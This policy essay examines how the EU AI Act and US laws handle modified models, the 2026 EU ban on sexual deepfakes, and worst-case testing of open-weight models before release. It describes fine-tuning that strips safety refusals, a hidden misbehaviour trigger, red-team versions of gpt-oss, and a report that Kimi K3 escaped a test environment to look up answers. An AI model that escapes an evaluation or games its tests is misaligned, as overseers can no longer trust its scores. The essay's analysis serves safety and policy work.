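Compute is a poor guide to how much a modification changes a model. In the fine-tuning experiments, models lost much of their safety training or became far better at a narrow skill with a tiny fraction of the compute needed to meet the one-third threshold.

In principle, the Commission could still act on a modification that used little compute, because compute is only an indicator of significant change. For example, it could argue that a small fine-tune significantly changed a model's systemic risk by making it much better at designing pathogens. But the FAQ presents the one-third figure as the condition itself, and a modifier who relied on it would have a decent defence.

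Lowering the threshold would have limited benefits. If the Commission cut it to one ten-millionth of the original compute, the hospital would have to describe its training data and write a copyright policy. It would not have to check whether the model still refused dangerous requests, because providers of ordinary GPAI models have no duty to test for safety. Thousands of small businesses would face the same paperwork. A lower threshold for models with systemic risk would require safety testing, but few small companies could manage the full set of duties.

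The guidelines also have no rule for adding up successive modifications by different people. Suppose three companies modify the 8-billion-parameter model in turn, each adding 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP of training. The total is 4.5 × 10^23 FLOP, almost twice the one-third line, but no company has crossed it. A single company might try to split one large modification into three releases, although a regulator could reasonably treat them as one.

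The original provider couldn't do this, because the Commission counts everything a provider does to its own model after the start of the main training run as part of the same model's lifecycle, and tells providers to keep tracking the total compute.

The guidelines leave a related gap just below the systemic-risk threshold. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another company adds 2 × 10^24. When the Commission assesses systemic risk, it counts the compute used to produce any existing weights that went into a model, so the total is 1.1 × 10^25 and the modified model should fall in the systemic-risk tier. But the second company added only 22% of the original compute, so it probably isn't a provider, and the developer never crossed the threshold. The guidelines don't specify who, if anyone, should notify the Commission.

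### Distillation

When a developer trains a student model on answers from a stronger teacher model, a form of distillation, the Commission counts the compute used to generate those answers only when assessing systemic risk, and only if the answers aren't publicly accessible. It doesn't count the compute used to train the teacher.

Fine-tuning the 8-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens of a frontier model's answers uses 4.8 × 10^21 FLOP. That is 2% of the one-third threshold, even if the frontier model took 10^26 FLOP to train. The fine-tuned model may gain abilities that would have taken its developer much more compute to produce through ordinary training.

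Counting the teacher's compute would cause the opposite problem. Any small model trained on a frontier model's answers would enter the systemic-risk tier, even if it was far weaker than its teacher. The Commission can instead designate a distilled model as having systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models, but it first has to become aware of the model.

### The open-source exemption

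Many modifiers start from an open-weight model. If that model has a free and open-source licence, the Act does not require its provider to document it for regulators or downstream companies, or to appoint a representative in the EU if the provider is based elsewhere. The provider still has to follow a copyright policy and publish a training summary. These exemptions don't apply to models with systemic risk.

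An open-weight model qualifies only if the provider publishes the weights, the architecture and information about the model's use, including its capabilities and limitations, and does not charge for the model. A model does not qualify if its licence bars commercial use or requires companies with very many users to ask for separate permission. Licences may rule out particular dangerous uses if the restriction is proportionate to the risk.

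Lawmakers reasoned that open models are already transparent, which is partly right because a modifier can test the weights and compare the model before and after fine-tuning. But the weights do not show where the training data came from or what the developer tested. A customer building on a closed model is entitled to documentation about the training data, while someone modifying an exempt open model may have only the public summary.

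A modifier that crosses the one-third threshold and releases the result under the same kind of licence could presumably claim the exemption too. If the model had no systemic risk, the modifier's only obligations would be the copyright policy and the training summary, both limited to the data it had added.

### Compute definitions in the United States

California's SB 53, a 2025 law, applies to "frontier models", which are models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. A model that used 9 × 10^25 operations in its first run and 2 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning would therefore count as a frontier model, with a total of 1.1 × 10^26.

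Both SB 53 and the European Commission count a developer's own later training toward a model's compute, so SB 53 is not stricter than the EU's rule on this point. SB 53 places its duties on a developer that has itself used, or plans to use, more than 10^26 operations on a model. A company that fine-tunes someone else's frontier model with little compute therefore seems to take on no duties under the law.

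An earlier California bill, SB 1047, dealt with such companies more directly. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Anyone who spent more than $10 million fine-tuning one of these with at least 3 × 10^25 operations would have become the developer of a new covered model. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, that threshold is 30% of the original compute, close to the EU's one-third. For a model trained with 10^27, California's threshold would still have been 3 × 10^25 operations, or 3%, while the EU's would rise to 3.3 × 10^26.

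The larger difference concerned modifications below the compute threshold. SB 1047 would have required the original developer to take reasonable care that neither its model nor anyone's derivative of it posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. Someone would therefore always have been responsible for a derivative, but a developer that had published its weights would have been responsible for changes it could neither see nor stop. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that focusing on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.

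New York's legislators tried to cover distillation in the version of the RAISE Act they passed in June 2025, which included any model distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million. A dollar threshold would exclude hobbyists and most small companies, but it would cover less as computing got cheaper.

### How little compute the frontier now takes

These thresholds assume that the most capable models are those that used the most compute. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gives a reason to doubt this. He wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used no more than 10^26 FLOP, and that many had used considerably less. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish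 clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, pointed out that "most" leaves room for the largest Claude models to have used more.

Some of the year's strongest models may therefore fall outside California's definition of a frontier model. The EU's lower threshold would still catch any that used more than 10^25 FLOP, but it has the same weakness. If better methods let a developer match an old model with a tenth of the compute, an equally capable successor to a model that took 5 × 10^25 FLOP would take 5 × 10^24 and fall outside the systemic-risk tier. The Commission can change the threshold or add benchmarks without a new law, but it would have to keep doing so as methods improve.

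Training a model with less compute also lowers its one-third threshold. The threshold is about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP for the 5 × 10^25 model and about 1.7 × 10^24 for the equivalent model trained with a tenth of the compute. A company that does a lot of reinforcement learning on an efficiently trained model could therefore become a provider, while the same training on an older, less efficiently trained model might not make it one.

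### Measuring behaviour instead

Kaplan was responding to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had suggested that laboratories pace their progress partly by pretraining loss. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Kaplan considers it an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. The measure is almost useless for judging reuse because it does not depend on the reinforcement learning that comes afterwards. Two companies that start from the same pretrained weights have models with the same pretraining loss, even if one has trained its copy never to refuse a request.

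A more promising idea is to compare what a model does before and after the modification. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) sets out how to do this. The study was written for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, but gives the researchers' views, not the Commission's.

They would test both versions in four broad areas, using a method from *A Framework for the Categorisation of General-Purpose AI Models*, and give each version a level in each area. The areas include comprehension and quantitative reasoning. The distance between the versions is the sum of the differences:

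Distance = Σ |level after − level before|.

Suppose the original model has levels of 3, 4, 3 and 4. One company raises the third level to 4, so the distance from the original is 1. Another company takes that version and raises the fourth level to 5. The distance is now 2, although each company changed the model by only 1.

Successive changes therefore add up, unless they push the same ability in opposite directions. If a regulator set the threshold at 1.5 and always compared a model with the original, the second company would become responsible for a new model after making only half the changes. That may seem unfair, but someone would have to examine the result.

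Pacchiardi's team also considered comparing the two versions' answers question by question. Their suggested score is 1 if the versions always agree, 0 if they agree no more than two independent models of the same accuracy would, and −1 if they disagree completely. The score would detect narrow changes, but it depends heavily on which questions the tester chooses. The team prefers the four broad levels because a GPAI model is by definition good at many things.

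That preference is a serious limitation for safety. Fine-tuning can halve a model's refusals, or make it misbehave only when someone mentions fishing, without changing its scores for comprehension or reasoning. Pacchiardi and colleagues recognise that a model's tendencies, and so its risks, can change while its abilities stay the same, but they leave measuring tendencies to future work.

The other difficulty is the cost of testing. The team expects testing to be "moderately burdensome", and the hospital with its 10 million tokens would probably find it more burdensome than that. A regulator could instead use something easier to measure, such as compute, money or the amount of data, but only after experiments had shown that the measure predicts how much behaviour changes. How well it does so would vary with the method of modification. Quantisation, for example, which stores each weight with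 fewer digits to make a model cheaper to run, can alter behaviour without further training, so training compute would not reflect the change.

The team suggests that regulators run these experiments for the few methods that most modifiers use. It sets no threshold because it regards that as a policy choice. It also doubts that developers will soon be able to predict how far a given amount of fine-tuning could change a model, so an original provider cannot yet rely on such predictions to cover other people's modifications.

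## Sexual deepfakes: a use moved to a higher tier after the harm

Fine-tuning an image generator to depict one real person takes far less compute than the EU's one-third threshold. Since late 2022, people have shared tens of thousands of these models, many apparently for making fake nudes. In 2026, EU lawmakers added AI systems that make sexual deepfakes to the AI Act's list of bans, a rare example of a use moving to a higher tier because of harm.

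### What the 2024 Act required

The AI Act of 2024 set transparency rules for image generators. Providers had to mark output, and deployers who published a deepfake (a realistic fake of a real person, place or event) had to disclose that it was fake. Sexual deepfakes were on neither the banned list nor the high-risk list.

Disclosing that an image is fake does little for the person in it. A person is humiliated when a colleague shares a fake nude of them, even if the colleague admits it is fake. When the ban took effect, Henna Virkkunen, the European Commissioner responsible for technology, said that removing images after the harm "or being transparent about it, is not nearly enough".

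According to the law firm VdA, deployers' disclosure duty has applied only since 2 August 2026. Lawmakers had adopted the ban by then, before anyone could see how well disclosure worked.

### Publicly shared models of real people

In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) counted the models that anyone could download to generate images of real people. They searched Civitai, where hobbyists share image generators, and Hugging Face, which hosts models of every kind. They counted model variants, which are existing models that someone has fine-tuned, in this case usually on pictures of one person.

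The researchers began with the 34,439 variants on Civitai that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity". By the end of 2024, people had downloaded them about 14.9 million times, an average of roughly 430 downloads each. The first appeared in November 2022, the month the site opened. In December 2024 alone, people uploaded almost 2,400.

Of the 100 most downloaded, 97 depicted women, one depicted a man and two depicted mixed groups. Nearly half showed film or television actors, and most of the rest showed musicians, pornographic performers or internet personalities. The tag also covered people who were hardly celebrities, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

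The researchers then searched both sites for variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux, two popular families of open-weight image generators. They dropped variants that few people had downloaded, and read the names and descriptions of the remaining 15,349 to judge what each was for.

| | Stable Diffusion | Flux |
|---|---|---|
| Variants in the sample | 10,991 | 4,358 |
| Variants that depict a real person | 810 (7%) | 1,271 (29%) |
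| Variants whose name signals sexual content | 411 (4%) | 208 (5%) |
| Variants that do both | 127 | 130 |

About 96% of the variants that depicted a real person depicted a woman. Uploads of "Celebrity" variants jumped in August 2024, when Flux came out and the AI Act entered into force.

These figures count tools rather than instances of abuse. Hawkins and his colleagues generated no images, for ethical reasons, and could not see what users made. Only 14.5% of the "Celebrity" variants carried the tag "sexy" and 0.2% the tag "nude", and some people presumably wanted harmless pictures of a favourite actor. But Civitai prohibited suggestive pictures of real people, so uploaders had a reason not to be open about what a variant was for. The study also missed anything people kept to themselves or shared privately, and one downloaded variant can produce any number of images.

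The study did not measure child sexual abuse material, which people usually share in more closed settings. It found no variants on Civitai built to produce realistic pictures of children, but Civitai reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for abuse material and removing five to ten such models a month.

Hawkins and colleagues also cite surveys that give some idea of the effect on young people. In the United States, 15% of high school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school. In Britain, 13% of teenagers had some experience of a sexual deepfake, though not necessarily one of themselves.

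### Grok

In early 2026, users of Grok, the AI assistant on the social media platform X, were able to generate thousands of nude images of people, including minors, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026). After an international outcry, X blocked Grok from undressing real people. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a paper on the technologies behind such images, cites an NBC News report that Apple had threatened to remove Grok from its App Store.

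Grok's users could ask the assistant for the images directly, without a modified model. The company ran the model on its own servers, so it could change the model's behaviour for everyone at once, which nobody can do for a modified model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

### What the ban covers

The new text prohibits placing on the market, putting into service or using two kinds of AI system. One generates realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. The other generates child sexual abuse material. The second prohibition does not apply where national law provides a defence, for example for police investigations or testing whether a system's safeguards work.

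A provider breaks the ban in either of two situations. The simpler one is when the system's intended purpose is to make such material, as with a "nudification" site that offers to undress people in photographs.

The other applies to general systems, and all of these conditions have to hold:

- The forbidden output is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result of the system's design, training or features.
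- Users can get it without a significant technical modification.
- The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent it, and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

An office assistant that can draw pictures would therefore be lawful if its filters work well and its provider fixes the gaps that users find. The same assistant without filters could be illegal, even if its provider never mentioned nudity in its marketing. This differs from the high-risk tier, where foreseeable misuse doesn't count.

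In the preamble, the European Parliament and Council explain that safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the output or make it sufficiently unlikely. A filter that is adequate in 2026 may therefore be inadequate in 2028, which would make the system illegal without any change in the law. Providers must also act on reports of misuse. The ban therefore includes something close to a reclassification trigger, which most of the Act's other tiers lack.

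To protect ordinary uses, lawmakers limited the ban on non-consensual images so that it does not cover cartoons, nudes of people who do not exist, medical images or images the depicted person has explicitly agreed to. Editing an existing intimate picture is also outside the ban if the edit does not expose more of the person or change the sexual activity shown.

A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system to make such material, so generating a nude by accident does not count. *How the EU plans to ban non-consensual ‘nudifier apps’* (Heinz and Batista Cabanas, 2026) describes the ban as covering users who create fake intimate images of real people, which may be too broad. A teenager who makes fake nudes of a classmate at home is not using the system professionally and so is probably not a deployer, although a regulator might argue that abusing someone else is never a purely private activity.

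### Was the original tier wrong at the start?

Lawmakers justified the ban by pointing to technological and social developments since they adopted the Act, including the widespread use of such systems. By their account, these developments made the original tier outdated.

The evidence only partly supports them. People had been uploading model variants depicting real women to Civitai for a year and a half by the time lawmakers finished the Act. Research that Hawkins's team cites found that the number of sexually explicit deepfake images rose by 87% from 2022 to 2023, and that one deepfake pornography site was getting up to 17 million visits a month. Lawmakers could have found all this out in early 2024. Leaving nudification sites off both lists was wrong from the start, because their purpose is obvious.

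General image generators are a harder case. Even if lawmakers had put sexual deepfakes on the high-risk list in 2024, a generator sold for advertising or illustration would have stayed out of the tier, because the rule classifies systems by the use their provider intends. The harm did grow in scale after 2024, as Flux and then Grok made convincing images easier to produce.

One reasonable defence of the 2024 decision is that lawmakers had assigned the problem to criminal law. In May 2024, a month before they completed the AI Act, they adopted a directive that requires member states to criminalise sharing sexual deepfakes without consent. On that reading, the omission was a choice about which legal tool to use, and the question is whether it was a good one.

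### How long the correction took

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| November 2022 | The first "Celebrity" variant appears on Civitai |
| August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
| December 2024 | Uploads of "Celebrity" variants reach almost 2,400 a month |
| November 2025 | The Commission proposes amendments to the Act, with no ban on sexual deepfakes |
| Early 2026 | Grok's users generate thousands of nude images |
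| March 2026 | The Council adds a ban to its negotiating position, and Parliament includes one too |
| May 2026 | Negotiators reach a provisional deal |
| July 2026 | The amending regulation becomes law |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban starts to apply |

The correction took just over four years from the first variants, or 28 months from the Act's entry into force. Once the Council took up the idea, the change took about nine months, including about four months for companies to adapt.

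The law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, confirms that the ban was missing from the Commission's original proposal. The Grok affair came between that proposal and the Council's mandate, so it probably did more to produce the ban than the 34,000 variants did, though the variants had been public for much longer. Politicians can act more easily on a scandal at a famous company than on a steady rise in uploads to a hobbyists' site.

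Lawmakers were also lucky that they were already amending the Act for other reasons. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) describes the ban as one part of a deal mainly meant to streamline the rules. The original Act took more than three years from proposal to adoption, and a separate law on deepfakes might have been slow too.

*AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, accepts that the harms are real but argues that lawmakers rushed the ban and used the wrong process, since the Act already provides for regular reviews of its list of bans. EDRi's main worry is that industry will use the same shortcut to weaken other rules, and it has a point. But a review could not have added the ban by itself. The Commission would still have had to propose a law, and the reviews had not led to one by November 2025.

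### Does the ban reach a shared model or its host?

The ban fits Grok and nudification sites well, since each has an operator who offers a finished service, but it fits a variant on a model-sharing site much less well.

The ban applies to AI systems, and a variant is often a small file that works only with the original model and some software. A regulator might decide that the file is not a system until someone combines it with the model and software. Placing something on the market also requires supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, though it can be free. Most uploaders appear to be hobbyists. "Celebrity" variants on Civitai had earned about $1,500 in tips in total, or roughly four cents per variant.

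Regulators may also target the company that released the original model, depending largely on how they interpret "significant technical modification". If they judge significance by effort, fine-tuning a model on pictures of one woman may not be significant, and the company would have to prevent it. Hawkins's team doubts that developers of open-weight models can fully do so. If regulators judge by effect, the fine-tuning is clearly significant, and the company would not be responsible. Under the preamble, regulators should take open-source releases into account when they decide which corrections are reasonable, which favours leniency.

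The host did not make the variant, so it is not an obvious provider either. A regulator could argue that a commercial site is the one placing a hobbyist's model on the market, but the ban is too new for courts to have settled this. A site that also let visitors run the variants on its own servers would be much easier to pursue.

The Commission has published draft guidelines on the ban and is taking comments until 8 January 2027. It has also used the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they keep nudification apps from spreading, according to its *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*. None of the four is mainly a site for sharing models, and what such sites should have to do is a wider question.

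Enforcement against the easy targets has started slowly. Nine of the ten leading nudification sites were still online on the day the ban took effect, according to an analysis for Green members of the European Parliament reported in NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The ten sites drew more than 38 million visits in October, over six million of them from the EU. Only one, governed by Estonian law, appeared to have gone. The first day is little evidence of how the ban will work in a year, but the threat of a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover did not persuade most operators to leave in advance.

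National authorities share enforcement with the Commission's AI Office, and some are not ready. A week earlier, 81 members of the European Parliament had warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for enforcing the ban. EDRi also points out that companies in the EU may still export systems that are illegal to sell there.

### The UK offence

British lawmakers have considered a narrower rule that targets the model itself. In early 2025, Williams and colleagues reported that the government's Crime and Policing Bill would introduce an offence covering AI models optimised to create child sexual abuse material.

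This kind of offence avoids several of the problems with the EU ban. Prosecutors need not show that the model is a complete system or that anyone supplied it commercially, so a file on a home computer could be enough. The offence also excludes general image generators, because nobody has optimised them for abuse.

Courts could have difficulty applying the word "optimised" when a variant's maker trained it on a mixture of material or gave it an innocent name. The offence also protects only children. Nearly all the variants that Hawkins's team counted depicted adult women, so it would not apply to them.

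### Punishing users instead

Some people would say the law should punish whoever makes or shares the image rather than rely on risk tiers. Most people use the generators lawfully. In the Hawkins sample, 93% of the Stable Diffusion variants did not depict a real person. People also made fake nudes with Photoshop long before AI. Criminal law punishes the person who chose to do harm, without requiring thousands of developers to prove that their filters are adequate.

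Prosecuting the people who make these images works badly at scale, however. The police have to identify the person who made the image, often from an anonymous account and perhaps in another country, and by then the victim has already suffered. Prosecutors could not handle the cases from even a small share of six million visits a month. When X blocked Grok from undressing real people, it stopped many users at once without having to identify them.

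The comparison is different for shared variants, because no company can switch them off and fewer people make them than use them. Only 2,804 accounts had uploaded the "Celebrity" variants on Civitai. Half of those accounts had uploaded just one, and one account had uploaded 975. Account bans and criminal law aimed at the most active uploaders could cut the supply of new variants, but they would not affect copies that people have already downloaded.

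The EU can enforce the AI Act's ban alongside criminal law, because the 2026 amendment still allows prosecution as long as nobody is punished twice for the same conduct. Member states have until June 2027 to put the 2024 directive into national law. The directive mainly covers sharing, so someone who makes a fake nude and keeps it may not be covered by either the directive or the AI Act's ban on use.

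## Testing a model before release for what others could make of it

The EU's ban on sexual deepfakes cannot remove the modified image generators that people have already downloaded. Before releasing a model, a developer can estimate what others could turn it into and base its risk tier on that estimate as well as on the model's current form.

Many safety tests cover only the model as released. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI point out that developers of open-weight models had been estimating harm from how often a model refused unsafe requests. Cheap fine-tuning can remove those refusals, as the experiments described earlier show. A developer who still relies on refusal rates alone risks setting the wrong tier from the start, even though the evidence against this method is public.

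### Danger thresholds and safety margins

The largest AI companies publish safety frameworks, which describe the abilities they would consider dangerous and what they will do if a model gets close to having them. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (November 2025) lists frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. A template by METR, a research group that tests AI models, illustrates a threshold: one unacceptable tier is for a model that can carry out cyberattacks of a given sophistication on its own.

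The EU has built this approach into the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Providers can show that they comply by following the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Its safety chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. Those that sign must define measurable tiers of model capability for the main systemic risks, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* points out that companies then have to decide in advance which capabilities would be unacceptable. Otherwise, they would decide around the time of release, when they have the most to lose by waiting.

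Signatories must also leave a safety margin below the threshold. It has to allow for improvements after the assessment, for tests that failed to bring out everything the model can do, and for people getting round the safeguards. A simple way to calculate what is left is:

Remaining margin = danger threshold − measured capability − gains others could add.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model becomes dangerous at 70 points on some test and scores 50. If the developer expects fine-tuning to add 9 points and better tools to add 5, the margin shrinks from 20 points to 6. If those gains turn out to be 50% larger than expected, they total 21 points, which puts the model 1 point above the danger threshold.

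Real gains do not add up this neatly, since one technique may achieve little after another. The developer can get a more reliable estimate by modifying the model itself and testing the result. The score then includes those gains, and the developer only has to allow for any it missed. The Code expects something like this. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises an appendix that requires testing to match the abilities of likely misusers and gives fine-tuning as one example.

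The Code requires the margin to suit the risk but does not specify its size. Companies must describe the margin to the AI Office and name the foreseeable conditions under which their case for release would no longer hold, so in effect each company sets some of its own triggers for reclassification.

### OpenAI's worst-case study

OpenAI tried the anticipatory approach on gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, open-weight models it released in August 2025. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) argued that a rigorous assessment of an open-weight release should include the ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model. OpenAI wanted to know whether an attacker could fine-tune the larger model to reach "High" capability, a danger threshold in the company's framework. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

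Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical skill, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build a model as good as gpt-oss-120b from scratch. Acting as this attacker, they made versions of gpt-oss-120b that almost never refused, and tried to make them as capable as possible in biology or cybersecurity. OpenAI did not release these versions.

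The team compared the results with those of o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already judged to be below High. For biology, it also compared them with those of three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

| Modified gpt-oss compared with | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| The original gpt-oss | Much better on many tests, partly because it no longer refused | Slightly better on the hardest puzzles, within the margin of error |
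| o3 | One point better on one in-house test and worse on the others; about level on outside tests | No better on any test |
| Open-weight models | Generally the strongest, often by a small amount | Not compared |

In the simulated computer networks, every model scored zero unless the testers gave it hints. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the modified model did not reach High capability in either field. The team also found that another open-weight model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level on most biology tests. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights.

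The study is good evidence about one kind of attacker using the methods of mid-2025. OpenAI wanted to release the model, so its results call for some caution, but its staff also had better training tools than almost any real attacker. They did not fine-tune the competing models, so the comparison probably exaggerates gpt-oss's lead over other open-weight models. The study may also understate what an attacker could achieve, because the specialist datasets were small, the other tools were basic, and the staff did not try training the model on the hazardous biology text that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

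The cybersecurity result quickly became outdated. Most of the failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management, that newer models have less trouble with. By July 2026, Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had completed a simulated network attack in government tests, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

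### Why open release makes the first rating final

A company that runs a model on its own servers can keep correcting it, as X did with Grok. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) notes that a developer loses much of this control once the model's files are widely distributed. The Code of Practice lists withdrawing or recalling a model as a measure for unacceptable risk, but withdrawing an open-weight model only stops new downloads from the developer's own page.

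This affects how much margin a model needs. If new methods add 3 points a year in the example above, the remaining margin of 6 is gone after two years. A company hosting the model could test it again each year and restrict access before then. The developer of an open-weight model could run the same test and learn that the model's tier was out of date, but could do nothing about the copies. An open-weight model's margin therefore has to last as long as the model would be useful to an attacker.

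Delaying the release of the weights temporarily gives a developer some of the advantages of hosting the model, and the Code mentions this as a possible safeguard. The delay helps only if the test results can still change the decision. The British and American governments' AI testing bodies published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026) on 23 July 2026, while only Moonshot had the weights. K3 scored 32% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, against 24% for GLM-5.2, another open-weight model. On 41 tasks involving the software that runs code inside the Chrome browser, K3 never gained full control, while the strongest comparison models did so on about 20.

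The testers also found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting these attacks. TechInformed reports that K3's hosting arrangement limited which tests they could run. Moonshot later released the weights.

### Training a model without the dangerous material

Since refusals are so easy to remove, some researchers have looked for safeguards that last. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that earlier techniques generally failed within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning (a step is one small update to the weights). These techniques mostly train a finished model to hide or suppress knowledge it already has. O'Brien's team, from the non-profit EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, tried to stop the model from learning that knowledge at all.

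They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, after filtering out text related to biological threats. A keyword list flagged suspect documents, and in some versions a small AI classifier then checked part of what the list had flagged. The strongest filter removed 8.4% of the documents in the main training stage and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. Filtering with the classifier took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

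The team measured knowledge with questions on biology that is related to biological weapons but harmless in itself. Picking the longest of the four answers was right 46% of the time, so the team removed questions that other models could guess from the answer choices alone. On a version of the test where the model could not compare the answers side by side, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their general knowledge and common sense did not suffer.

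The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on relevant scientific text. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens, more than ten times what the earlier techniques withstood. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge either, but it quickly undid one of the best earlier techniques.

A filtered model can still use dangerous information if someone puts it in the prompt or lets the model search for it. Combining the filter with one of the earlier techniques helped against this, but no combination held when the researchers both fine-tuned a model and gave it the relevant text. They consider this weakness less serious than it looks, because anyone who can give a model the right documents could also read them. I expect that to be less true of a model that explains the documents well.

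The experiment also provides little evidence about determined attackers or large models. The longest fine-tuning run took 17 hours on two chips, far less than a million-dollar budget would buy, and the models were weak for their size. OpenAI's result with gpt-oss was less encouraging. The company roughly halved the amount of several biology datasets in its training, yet the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, an OpenAI model without that reduction. Halving the data may still leave a large model plenty to learn from, whereas O'Brien's filters were meant to remove nearly all the data they targeted.

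### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot applied the same idea to hacking in Kimi K3.1 Pro, a much larger model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, which it announced in October 2026. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that the model's ability to attack software had risen steadily during the later stages of training, although Moonshot had not set out to teach it. The company removed security-related material from those stages and kept the general coding tasks.

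It then gave the model recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel, and counted how often it produced a working attack within three attempts. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports these scores:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
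| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |

The cuts lowered the model's score by 9.5 points. Without them it would have scored 57.2 points higher than its predecessor, so they removed about a sixth of the gain. The reduction was probably this small because attacking software draws on the same skills as writing and debugging it, and Moonshot wanted to keep those skills. Filtering may work better for biology, because much of the danger there comes from specific knowledge.

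Few developers publish a comparison with and without a safeguard, and this one shows that filtering has a measurable effect at the scale of a leading model. Nobody outside Moonshot had modified either version, so the scores do not measure how many of the 9.5 points someone could regain by fine-tuning the filtered model on the missing material.

### Can anyone test for the worst case?

Critics can fairly object that nobody knows the worst case. Williams and colleagues think upstream developers are unlikely to predict the risks of every possible modification. Testers can try only the methods they know, and attackers will have better ones next year. Test scores can also mislead. According to Constantin, Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment in August 2026 and looked up the answers online.

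A developer can still answer the narrower question of how far a particular attacker could get with a particular budget. Others can then dispute the assumed budget or repeat the test with newer methods, which is harder to do with a general assurance that the model is safe. OpenAI's choice of attacker was sensible, because someone who can already build an equally good model gains little from the release and can be left out of the test.

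The usual response to better methods is to test again later. The Code requires signatories to keep evaluating a model at set trigger points and to monitor it after release, for example by following public forums and software repositories. For an open-weight model, these steps can warn defenders and inform the next release, but they cannot fix the current one.

### Open models and marginal risk

The other serious objection is that worst-case ratings would penalise open release. A skilled person could make a dangerous derivative of almost any capable model. If that derivative set the tier, most capable open-weight models would end up in the top tier, much like the spam filter whose assessor listed ten speculative reuses. The public would then lose some of the benefits of open release. O'Brien and colleagues mention transparency and independent research, and Moonshot argues that open models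 help more organisations find flaws in their own software, including old systems that get little attention.

Reserving worst-case testing for the gravest harms would partly limit the burden on developers. OpenAI ran its tests in two fields, and the Code's safety chapter applies to only a few companies. A hospital that publishes a small model for summarising notes would not need to imagine every misuse of it.

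The rest of the reply is to judge a release by its marginal risk, the harm it makes possible beyond what people can already do with existing tools. By this standard, Moonshot's cuts look more useful than the drop from 90.5% to 81% suggests, because they moved K3.1 Pro from above DeepSeek's model to below it. An attacker who could already download DeepSeek's model would gain little from K3.1 Pro, as measured by this test.

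Much depends on what the developer counts as already available. Moonshot also points out that K3.1 Pro is behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. But a closed model comes with filters and monitoring that an attacker has to get past. NIST reports that testers switched off the American models' safeguards in the government assessment of K3. That is a fair way to compare ability, but it overstates what the public can get from those models, so other open-weight models make a better baseline.

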